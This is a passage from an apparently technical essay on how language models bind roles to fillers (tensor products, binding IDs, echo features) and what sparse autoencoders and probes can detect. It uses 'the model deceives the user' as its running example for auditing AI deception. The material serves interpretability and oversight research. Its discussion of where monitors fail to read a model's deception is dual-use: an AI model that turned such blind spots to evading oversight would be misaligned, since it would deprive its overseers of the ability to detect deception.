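If we bind agents with $A$ and patients with $B$, the two sentences about deception get different vectors. We can check whether feature $v_i$ is present in the agent by taking the inner product of $z$ with $Av_i$.

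This needs no extra dimensions, but it adds noise. A network with $m$ features has to fit $2m$ directions into the same space, $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ for each feature, and a list of ten items would require $10m$. The crowding is severe in two dimensions. Suppose $A$ leaves vectors unchanged and $B$ rotates them by a quarter turn, so that *user* as patient is (−1, 0) and *model* as patient is (0, 1). Then "the user deceives the model" is (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2), but "the model deceives the user" is (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), so the representation of the dangerous sentence is lost. With thousands of dimensions and random rotations, the directions are nearly perpendicular and interfere only slightly.

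Wattenberg and Viégas treat matrices and tensors as separate classes of mechanism, but the algebra is the same. Number $k$ of the vector $W(f \otimes r)$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{kij}\, f_i\, r_j = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j W_{kij}\, r_j\Big) f_i$$

For a fixed role, the part in brackets is just a matrix. If we call it $M_r$, then

$$W(f \otimes r) = M_r f$$

and a transformed tensor product is additive matrix binding with one matrix per role. It works the other way too. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one can choose $W$ so that the two matrices are any $A$ and $B$ one likes. The difference appears only when there are more roles than role dimensions. The matrices are then related to each other, because each is a weighted sum of the same few basic matrices.

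The matrix form is easier to recognize in a transformer. An attention head takes information from one token, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to another token's residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the resemblance is imperfect. An attention head's matrix has low rank, so it can carry over only some features. The matrices of different heads also may not be nearly orthogonal, and the network rescales its activations.

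### Squeezing the product into a short vector

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compresses the table by adding up its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. The operation is circular convolution. For a role $c$ and a filler $x$ with $n$ numbers each, it gives

$$t_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\, x_{j-k}$$

where the subscripts start again from zero after $n-1$. For the two matrices in the deception example, it adds the main diagonal to get one number and the other diagonal to get the second. "The model deceives the user" becomes (2, 0) and "the user deceives the model" becomes (0, 2), so half as many numbers still separate them. But *model* as agent and *user* as patient both become (1, 0), so these two pairs are now indistinguishable.

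Plate avoids such coincidences by using long random vectors, whose numbers have mean zero and variance $1/n$. To unbind, he applies a similar operation called circular correlation:

$$y_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\, t_{k+j}$$

The result is only approximately $x$, even if the vector holds a single pair. The noise in each number has a variance of about $1/n$, so it is as large as the number itself. The filler's exact values can't be read from the result, but its overall direction survives, so the result's inner product is close to 1 with the correct filler and close to 0 with other random vectors. A *clean-up memory*, a list of all known fillers, then supplies the closest match. Plate estimates that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. That is about 60 bits, very little for 512 numbers but enough to recognize items already on the list.

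Another family of schemes uses vectors of zeros and ones. Wattenberg and Viégas give a version that binds $x$ and $y$ by

$$z = x \oplus P(y)$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, and $P$ shuffles the bits in a fixed way. If $x$ is 1100, $y$ is 1010 and $P$ moves each bit one place to the right, then $P(y)$ is 0101 and $z$ is 1001. Anyone who knows $y$ can recover $x$ exactly, since 1001 ⊕ 0101 is 1100. The shuffle is there because XOR ignores order, and because without it any vector bound to itself would give all zeros. The bound vector is no longer than its parts, but the method needs extremely long vectors to store and read out several things reliably.

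If we write the bits as 1 and −1, XOR becomes elementwise multiplication. Multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so the role vector is its own unbinding vector. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* uses this property to retrieve the value of a variable.

*Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2020) shows that all of these schemes are compressed tensor products, though they look quite different. Each corresponds to a particular choice of vectors and $W$ in McCoy and colleagues' formula. When the vectors stand for mixtures of a few features, the compression may lose nothing. In a simulation by Frady and colleagues, identifying the features in a single item took vectors of about 40 numbers, while recovering the full table from a number-by-number product took about 140.

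Accuracy also depends on how the features are read from the vector. Checking one feature at a time with an inner product gives a noisy answer, with an error that falls with the square root of the dimension. Searching for the smallest set of features that explains the whole vector is almost perfectly accurate under the right conditions, but it fails abruptly when too many features are active, whereas inner products get worse gradually.

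### Structures inside structures

"The tester suspects that the model deceives the user" contains another sentence, "the model deceives the user". With tensor products, the table for the inner sentence can itself be a filler, bound to a role such as *content*. Each level of nesting multiplies the size by $d_r$, so $k$ levels take $d_f \times d_r^k$ numbers. With fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 10, five levels take ten million numbers. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also arrived at about ten million units for five levels, and considered the scheme implausible because of that size. Plate notes that Smolensky proposed a hard limit on depth to keep the size manageable.

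Matrices avoid this growth. The user in the inner sentence is the patient of the content, so its vector is $M_{\text{content}} M_{\text{patient}}\,\text{user}$, which has the same number of dimensions as any other. This preserves the order of nesting because matrix products generally depend on order. Circular convolution also keeps the number of dimensions fixed, but it gives the same result in either order, so "patient of the content" and "content of the patient" would be identical unless each level has its own role vectors. In both schemes, nesting adds noise, which grows with the number of items in the sum.

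Nesting also helps with Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of representing two events at once, such as the model deceiving the tester while the user helps the developer. If we add the two events' tensor products, the agent role contains both the model and the user. Smolensky builds more specific roles from parts, so the model's pair becomes model ⊗ (deceives ⊗ agent) and the user's becomes user ⊗ (helps ⊗ agent). Unlike the specific features that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to, these roles are related, since *deceives* and *agent* have the same vectors wherever they occur. But the dimensions still multiply, and two deceptions at once would cause the same confusion. Frady and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer dimensions, in which each event is multiplied by a random "key" vector before the events are added. This keeps any two events distinct but adds some noise.

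### Binding across tokens

All these schemes put the filler and the role into one vector. A transformer has a vector at every token, so it can leave the filler where it is and store a reference to it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways to do this and cite studies that seem to have found each in language models.

A *pointer* stores the position of another token. If $t_i$ is the activation at token $i$ and $p_j$ is a vector for position $j$, then

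$$z_i = t_i + A_r p_j$$

records that token $i$ stands in relation $r$ to whatever is at position $j$. The activation stays the same length and gains only one extra term, so there is little noise. But a position means nothing without the text. If the verb *deceives* points to its agent at position 12, one has to look up token 12 to learn whether the agent is the model or the user. Adding a sentence at the start of the text would also change the pointer, although the relation would be the same.

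A *shared identifier* works like a customer number that appears in two tables of a database. A matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ picks out a small part of each activation to serve as a tag, and two tokens belong together if their tags nearly match:

$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_j$$

The tags take up a few dimensions of every activation. The number of dimensions depends on how many things a text has to keep apart, not on the size of the vocabulary. Errors occur when two unrelated tags happen to be close together. Like pointers, tags can change from one text to the next, so neither gives "the model as deceiver" a fixed direction.

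### When a tensor product is only a lookup table

Leaving references aside, a code for structures can represent a sentence as a sum with one vector $e(f, r)$ for each pair. In an *atomic* code, these vectors are unrelated to each other, like the pair features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. In a *systematic* code, the network computes them from shared parts:

$$e(f, r) = W(f \otimes r)$$

Every filler has one vector for all its roles, and every role has one vector for all its fillers.

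The formula alone does not guarantee this. Suppose there are 1,000 fillers, each with a vector that has a single 1 in its own place and zeros everywhere else, and the role vectors are built the same way. Then $f \otimes r$ is a table with a single 1, in a different place for every pair, and $W$ can map that place to any vector. McCoy and colleagues point out that $W$ is then a lookup table for pairs. The same is true whenever the fillers are all linearly independent and so are the roles. Exact unbinding already requires independent roles within a structure, so whether $W$ can act as a lookup table usually depends on whether the filler space has fewer dimensions than there are fillers.

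Sharing greatly reduces how many numbers a code needs. With 50,000 words, 100 roles and activations of 4,000 numbers, an atomic code needs 5 million vectors, or 20 billion numbers. A systematic code with filler vectors of 500 numbers and role vectors of 20 needs 40 million numbers for $W$ and about 25 million for the words and roles, roughly 300 times fewer in total.

A good fit therefore does not show that a code is systematic. McCoy and colleagues showed this with two networks whose codes they had designed, one a tensor product and the other a random vector for every pair. Their tensor product formula fitted both networks well on the pairs used for fitting, but on held-out pairs it worked for the first network and failed completely for the second. When they fit the formula to other networks, they add a penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, which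 makes it harder for the formula to become a lookup table.

### Working out an unseen pair

With a systematic code, we can sometimes calculate the vector of a pair that we have never observed. Suppose we have seen several fillers $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in role $r$, and a new filler is a weighted sum of them, $f^* = \sum_k c_k f_k$. Since $M_r$ is linear,

$$e(f^*, r) = M_r f^* = \sum_k c_k\, M_r f_k = \sum_k c_k\, e(f_k, r)$$

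so the unseen vector is the same weighted sum of vectors we have seen. The condition is that the new filler lies in the *span* of the fillers seen in that role, meaning the set of all their weighted sums.

Say that we have never seen the model deceive anyone, but have seen users and testers do it, and have seen all three being deceived. With made-up vectors of three numbers:

| Filler | As patient | As agent |
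|---|---|---|
| user | (0, 2, 2) | (3, 1, 0) |
| tester | (2, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 2) |
| model | (1, 1, 3) | not seen |

The vector for the model as patient is exactly halfway between the vectors for the user and the tester as patients. If the patient matrix maps different fillers to different vectors, the model's filler vector is also halfway between theirs, so the vector for the model as agent must be (2, 1, 1).

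The condition can easily fail in the cases that matter for safety. If all the deceivers we have seen are people, the model's vector may have a component, perhaps for being software, that none of theirs has. The observed pairs then don't determine where $M_{\text{agent}}$ sends that component, so infinitely many matrices fit the data equally well. Examples with other software as the agent would help. Even when the model's vector is in the span, the estimate may be poor if it requires large weights $c_k$, because they multiply any errors in the observed vectors. The calculation also assumes that the network follows its usual pattern for the new pair, which it might not if the pair never occurred in training.

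An unseen combination of familiar pairs is much easier. Smolensky notes that the vectors for the strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by* always satisfy $ax - bx - ay + by = 0$, however the network represents the pairs. In the same way, if the verb stays the same, the vector for "the model deceives the user" equals

$$\text{“model deceives tester”} + \text{“developer deceives user”} - \text{“developer deceives tester”}$$

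This only requires that the pairs add together, so it holds even for an atomic code. But it cannot supply *model-as-agent* if that pair has never appeared in any sentence.

### Composition and superposition

A network has to fit all these pairs into a limited space. Olah argues that people use the term "distributed representation" for two different ways of using that space. In *composition*, a network builds each item from independent features, such as *green* and *square*, that it can reuse in other items. In *superposition*, it stores more items than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity.

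In his example of coloured shapes, borrowed from Thorpe, the compositional code has separate neurons for colours and shapes, eight in total. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, one for each coloured shape. But in a dense code the patterns for a green square and a green circle needn't share anything, and a linear probe can't pick out most of the colours or shapes.

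The two strategies compete because $m$ on-off neurons have only $2^m$ states. Features that combine freely need a state for every combination, while items that never combine need only one each. One of Thorpe's codes mixes the strategies by having several colours share neurons with each other and several shapes do the same. This works because an object has only one colour and one shape.

A full-sized tensor product is composition: any filler can go with any role, and there are enough dimensions for all of them. Squeezing it into an activation puts the pairs in superposition, which works only if few of them are active together. Frady and colleagues quote a rule from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To recover $K$ active items out of $M$ possible ones, a vector needs about

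$$N \ge C\, K \log\frac{M}{K}$$

numbers, where $C$ is a constant of roughly 1. For the 5 million pairs above, this comes to about 130 numbers if 10 pairs are active and about 2,900 if 300 are. (Pairs built from shared parts need somewhat more, because their directions are not fully random.) Doubling the number of possible pairs would hardly change these figures, but doubling the number active at once would nearly double them. Confusion about who did what is therefore most likely at tokens that have to summarize a long passage.

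## Evidence that trained networks bind roles to fillers

A designer can build any of these binding schemes into a network, but the first premise of the argument about hidden combinations requires that language models learn binding through ordinary training, without anyone building it in. Researchers first looked for learned binding in small networks that had to remember the order of a list.

### Fitting a tensor product to a network

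McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, studied recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary in a vector. They trained an encoder to compress a list of up to six digits into one vector, and a decoder to reproduce the list from that vector. The encoder could store the list in any way that the decoder could read. To find out which way it had learned, they used a procedure that they later named DISCOVER:

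1. Choose fillers and roles. For the list 5, 2, 4, the fillers are the digits, and the roles might be *first*, *second* and *third*.
2. Fit the transformed tensor product $W(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k) + b$ to the encoder's vectors, by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$. The network itself stays as it is.
3. Feed the formula's vectors to the original decoder, with no further training, and count how often it still outputs the whole list correctly.

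The last step catches fits that are numerically close but lose information the decoder uses. It also lets researchers compare different guesses about the roles. One guess, called "bag of words", is that the network doesn't bind roles to fillers at all. Every item then has the same role, so the formula is a plain sum of fillers.

For a network that read the digits from left to right, the formula worked on over 99% of lists when each role gave a digit's position counted from both ends, 87% when positions were counted only from the left, and 11% when they were counted only from the right. A second network combined digits along the branches of a tree, and only roles that gave a digit's place in the tree fitted it. A third read the list in both directions, and none of the six role schemes fitted it well. It was also worse at its task, reproducing about 83% of lists. It may have used roles that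 nobody tried, or a different kind of code, or it may never have learned a reliable code for order.

The results for real sentences were much weaker. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues also tested four networks that turn an English sentence into a vector, and checked whether classifiers gave the same answers for the real vectors as for the approximations. A bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme for judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity of meaning. Structure helped more for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement for one of the tree-based networks was 76% with tree roles and 58% with a bag of words. They guessed that these networks stored a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure.

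Training may explain the difference, because reproducing a list requires knowing its order, but one can often judge the sentiment of a review from its words alone. In a 2026 paper that supports this, McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Positions counted from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in all twelve combinations of network and task, and a bag of words failed in all of them. When they trained the same kinds of network to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter, the bag of words fitted reasonably well. Most of these networks kept some trace of the order, but their outputs didn't depend on it much.

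The evidence on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is mixed. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and compares their output vectors in a shared space. Earlier studies found that it often mixes up which attribute belongs to which object, so it might match an image of a red cube beside a blue sphere with the caption "a blue cube beside a red sphere". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the confusion to the comparison between image and text rather than to either encoder's vectors. If that is right, a model can behave as though it doesn't bind even when its vectors contain the bindings.

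### Seven language models

A transformer has a vector at every token, so it is not obvious which one represents a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop because it is the first that can contain information from every word. They used seven models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

They first checked that the full stop really does hold the sentence, by training a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from that one vector. It was right on every sentence like "The spy helped the poet". It was typically right on more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and on more than half of the sentences with a more complicated grammar. (One wrong word counted as a failure.)

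The decoder then received vectors computed with the tensor product formula instead of the real ones. It still made no mistakes on the simple sentences, with the roles *subject*, *verb* and *object*, and it did about as well on the lists as it had with the real vectors. A bag of words wouldn't have been enough, since the decoder had to tell "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain".

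For the complicated sentences, roles based on a word's position fitted much better than roles based on its grammatical function, even when the researchers trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vectors at full stops therefore seem to record mainly word order. An auditor could use the words and their order to work out who deceived whom, but would have to analyse the grammar to do so, because the deceiver can come last, as in "The user was deceived by the model".

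At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reproduced 96% of complicated sentences from the formula's approximations but only 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors are a noisy version of a tensor product and the formula removes the noise. This fits limitivism, the view that networks are only approximately symbolic. But the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it can also restore details that the language model has lost. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how much of the sentence the model retains.

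### Replacing the vectors of a working model

A separately trained decoder might read information that the language model never uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran the test inside GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a short Python program, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and over 96% of the problems in each of the other four tasks.

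The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors at every token in the part of the prompt that changed, in all 25 layers, and had the model write its answer from the replacements. In the role scheme that worked best, each token's vectors hold information about that token and every token before it. A role combines the position of the word being held with the position of the token holding it. For example, at *poet* in "The spy helped the poet", the filler *spy* has the role "subject noun, as held at the object noun".

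With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest gap in average accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token held only itself did worse, so a single activation probably contains many filler-role pairs.

The winning scheme probably didn't win because of its large number of roles (3,771 for the Python task), although more roles give a formula more numbers to adjust. For syllogisms, it had 1,772 roles and beat a scheme based on word order that had 1,956. In the experiments with letters, a scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, lost to one with 21.

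### Editing one pair at a time

If an activation is a sum of pairs, replacing one pair should change one part of what the model does. In the earlier notation, $e(f, r)$ is the vector for filler $f$ in role $r$. To turn a sentence in which the spy helps the poet into one in which an astronaut does, one computes

$$x' = x - e(\text{spy}, \text{subject}) + e(\text{astronaut}, \text{subject})$$

and runs the rest of the model on $x'$. The formula supplies both pair vectors. Since later tokens also hold the spy, the edit has to be repeated at each of them, with the matching role.

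McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and on average 90.3% of edits had exactly the expected effect. These are some of the kinds:

| Edit | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change an item in a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
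| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

The edits that change roles are the most relevant to the question of who deceives whom, because they keep the words and change only how the words relate to each other. After one such edit, GPT-OSS treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When an edit moved a relative clause to a plural noun, the model also changed the clause's verb from singular to plural.

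These edits could have worked by changing only the word order. To test this, the researchers found pairs of edits that move an adjective by the same number of words but change the grammar differently. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same shift takes it from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only the word order, either edit would work on either sentence.

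The right edit worked at least 94% of the time. The wrong edit worked at most 7% of the time in twelve of the sixteen comparisons, but 38% to 61% of the time in the other four, which all involved relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore represents grammatical position in this task, though not always separately from word order.

When the researchers edited only the word's own token, changing the filler still worked nearly as well, but changing the role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to keep a word's identity mostly at its own token and to spread its place in the structure over several tokens. This matters for any tool that reads one token at a time, as SAEs do.

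### Whether the pairs share parts

All the results so far are compatible with an atomic code, in which each role-filler pair has its own unrelated vector. The tensor product formula can fit such a code by acting as a lookup table. The edits would also work, since subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's doesn't require the two vectors to be related.

McCoy and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of code by leaving some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For instance, they might leave out every list with C in third place but include lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place. The network had seen lists with C in third place during its own training, so it has a vector for that pair. The formula can calculate this vector if it comes from a shared C and a shared *third*, but not if the code is atomic, because then the other pairs contain no information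 about it. The test separated the systematic code from the atomic one in a control with two networks whose codes the researchers had designed.

Even with an atomic code, a guesser could sometimes be right. Suppose a list contains $n$ pairs that were missing from the fit. The guesser puts all the other letters in their places, which leaves $n$ letters for $n$ gaps. There are $n!$ ways to fill the gaps and one of them is correct, so the best possible accuracy is

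$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

This is 100% for one missing pair, so a list with only one missing pair is useless as a test. It is 50% for two, about 17% for three and about 4% for four.

With several missing pairs, the formula did far better than this baseline for nearly all the letter networks, all seven language models, and five of the six tasks on GPT-OSS. The exceptions were a transformer trained to interleave letters, the first layer of some of the language models, and arithmetic. In a preliminary arithmetic run with two missing pairs, accuracy was 43%, below the baseline.

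The failure on arithmetic may be due more to the small number of digits than to GPT-OSS. The researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each place in the calculation, so the withheld digits may not have been in the span of the remaining seven. For the word lists, they withheld only 20 of 300 nouns from each place. It is therefore unknown whether the code for arithmetic is atomic or systematic.

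The test also needed the penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions to zero. In preliminary runs on three of the language models, accuracy with five missing pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The penalty changes only the formula, so it can't add shared parts to the network's vectors. It rules out the lookup table, and the remaining solutions predict unseen pairs well only if the network's vectors follow a common pattern. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength using different missing pairs from those in the final test.

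The pairs were left out of the fit but not out of the language models' training, so the earlier doubt about very rare pairs remains. McCoy and colleagues also say that a network may have atomic features as well as systematic ones, so a very common pair could have both.

### The Othello board

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello. It receives only lists of moves and learns to predict which moves are legal next, but its activations contain the state of the whole board. Linear probes can read this state with one direction for each combination of a square and its contents (empty, a piece of the player about to move, or an opponent's piece), which makes 192 directions for the 64 squares. Each direction is a pair feature, with the square as the role and the contents as the filler.

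Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions share parts. Their probe turns the activation into a small matrix $B$ and scores the contents $c$ of square $s$ by

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

The probe assigns one vector $r_s$ to each square and one vector $f_c$ to each kind of contents. With 52-dimensional square vectors and 2-dimensional contents vectors, it was 99% accurate, as were the 192 linear probes. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 in total for the linear probes.

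The saving in parameters might show only that the 192 directions occupy few dimensions, not that they are built from representations of squares and contents. Lee and colleagues therefore compressed the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps only a matrix's most important dimensions. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed probes were 85% accurate, and they needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. The comparison slightly favors the tensor product probe, because it was trained to read the board, whereas truncation only keeps the matrix of directions close to the original.

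Probe accuracy is weak evidence of binding here. As a control, the researchers made artificial activations that used an atomic code. They gave each square-contents pair its own random vector and added up the 64 vectors for each board. A tensor product probe still read these activations with 99% accuracy.

The square vectors from the OthelloGPT probe matched the layout of the board more closely than those from the random-code control. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, while many more unrelated squares were among the nearest neighbours in the control. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were for OthelloGPT, 24% for the random-code control, and 3% for a second control that used boards filled at random. The random-code control used the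 same kind of probe and the same boards, so the extra regularity must come from OthelloGPT's own activations.

Lee and colleagues claim that the linear directions in OthelloGPT can be factored into shared parts, but not that the model natively represents the board as a tensor product. If the square vectors have 64 numbers, their probe is the linear probes written another way. When they used each kind of probe to edit the board inside the model, both changed its predicted moves with almost no errors, so this experiment isn't evidence for one description over the other. If the directions do share parts, an SAE could still find a direction for each pair, as the linear probes did, without showing that the pairs are related.

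### Tags shared between tokens

Language models also bind items that stay at separate tokens. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave language models short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where each of them lives. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, or *binding IDs*, to the tokens that belong together:

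$$z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad z_{\text{France}} = f(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$$

Bob and Thailand get $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$. To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose tag matches hers, using the shared identifier described earlier. Plain addition is enough because each of these tokens represents only one name or country.

To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over 500 texts, which cancelled out the particular names and countries. They used this difference to swap the two countries' tags in LLaMA-30b. The model's accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the two names' tags had the same effect. When both pairs were swapped, the model again answered correctly at least 97% of the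 time. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

The tags record neither the names nor the exact positions of the tokens. When the researchers altered the model's position information so that the two names traded places, the model's answers hardly changed. Tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three people, accuracy was 88% with tags taken from other texts about capitals and 71% with tags from questions about coloured shapes. With tags from short biographies, it was 47%, not far above the 33% expected by chance.

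The researchers found such tags in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. But the mechanism is not universal, because on one question-answering task the model bound items in another way. When a model uses tags, no single token shows that Alice lives in France, so a monitor would have to compare the tags of two tokens.

### Three ways to look up an answer

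With only two or three people in a text, different mechanisms can give the same answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty groups and found that models combine three:

- The *positional* mechanism looks up the answer by the group's place in the list, such as the second group.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
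- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's own token.

These models process each token using only that token and the text before it, which explains the seemingly roundabout reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", the token *Tim* can't hold any information about tea, so the model needs another way to retrieve *Tim* when asked who loves tea.

The experiment uses two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers run the model on the second text and copy its activation at the last token into the run on the first, just before the model looks up its answer. The new answer reveals what the activation contained:

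| What the copied activation contains | Answer about the first text |
|---|---|
| The place of the group (second) | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks and two of them on ten. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of twenty, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right one. In the middle, the models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

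An answer of "pie" could also mean that the copied activation contained the word itself and no pointer. To test this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. If the activation had contained the word, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later, after the lookup.

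They then combined the three mechanisms in a simple additive formula, with a blurred peak for position and sharp peaks for the other two. Its predictions for one Gemma model scored about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone, without blur, scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the answers as equally likely (0.50). Much of the improvement comes from the blur, since blurred position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its group.

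Binding became less reliable in longer texts. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal nearly vanished for most groups in the first half of the text. A tool that read these bindings perfectly would sometimes find no definite answer, because the model has no definite representation of which items go together.

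### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments make a good case that language models bind the parts of what they read, but it is less clear which scheme they use. The common vector schemes are all compressed tensor products, so DISCOVER succeeds whichever of them a network has learned. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only what the schemes share, which is that fillers combine with roles by multiplication and the results are added together. They don't claim that a network computes tensor products, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

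A fit can also succeed when the network has less structure than the roles assume. If a network records only positions from the left, roles that count from both ends will still fit it perfectly, because the formula doesn't have to use the positions from the right. The researchers used the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although the layers probably differ in what they represent.

In all of this work, people decided beforehand what to look for. For GPT-OSS, the researchers wrote rules for each task that assigned every token its role. Lee and colleagues note that their probe has the same limitation, since it works only if one already knows that the board consists of squares and contents. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned its roles from data, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to use it here because they wanted to study how a network represents structure separately from which structure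 it represents. An auditor looking for an unknown danger would have to work out both at once.

The texts were also very regular. The sentences about people drew on 80 occupations. The tests with missing pairs used one sentence pattern at a time, so that removing a word from one role removed it under every plausible role scheme. A short program could solve any of the six tasks given to GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues note that most uses of language are only partly systematic, and they leave those uses for future work.

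For deception, the choice of roles may matter most. The roles in these experiments are places in a text or on a board, such as the subject noun, the second letter of a list or a particular square. The role *deceiver* would instead have to stay the same across different wording and grammar, as in "the model deceived the user", "the user was deceived by the model" and "the user believed the model's false report". Every text in the experiments also stated its structure explicitly. A model that is deceiving someone will usually not have read a sentence that describes the deception, so it would have to work out the roles itself before it could bind anything to them.

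## What a dictionary can learn from bound representations

If language models do bind fillers to roles in one of these ways, we can use the algebra to predict much of what a sparse autoencoder can find before training one. What it can find depends on how many directions the binding scheme creates and whether those directions stay the same across texts.

### Two latents for one concept

Wattenberg and Viégas consider an idealized network with $m$ concepts, whose directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are nearly perpendicular. To represent an ordered pair, the network leaves the first vector as it is and multiplies the second by a fixed random matrix $A$:

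$$z = x + Ay$$

If $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_i b_i v_i$, then

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,(A v_i)$$

which is a weighted sum of $2m$ directions. In their setup, each concept occurs in $x$ with probability $1/m$ and independently in $y$ with the same probability, so only about two directions are active at once. Data like this has the form that dictionary learning assumes. A capable algorithm should find all $2m$ directions, one for each concept in first place and another for the same concept in second place. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates *echo features*.

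A dictionary can't save space by using one latent for both $v_i$ and $Av_i$. If $A$ preserves lengths, these are nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, and the direction that fits both equally well is halfway between them. When only $v_i$ is present, a latent with that direction recovers at best half of it and wrongly adds an equal amount of $Av_i$.

Echo features mostly help in identifying who deceives whom. If $x$ holds the agent and $y$ the patient, the dictionary has separate latents for the model as agent and the model as patient. But it doesn't mark the two as the same concept, which can mislead anyone who uses latents to change a model's behaviour.

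Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one, $t_i' = t_i + A t_{i-1}$. The result has a direction $v_{tox}$ for toxic content at the current token and a direction $Av_{tox}$ for toxic content at the previous token. Researchers who trained a probe only on texts with harmless final words could end up with $Av_{tox}$. This direction would predict toxic text well, but subtracting it might do little to prevent toxic text if the next word depends mainly on $v_{tox}$. The example is hypothetical and they call their arguments conjectural, but they cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for changing it.

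### A latent for every combination

The number of directions grows much faster if the network multiplies the two vectors. Let $\pi$ be a linear map that squeezes the table $xy^{\top}$ into an activation. Then

$$\pi(xy^{\top}) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^{\top})$$

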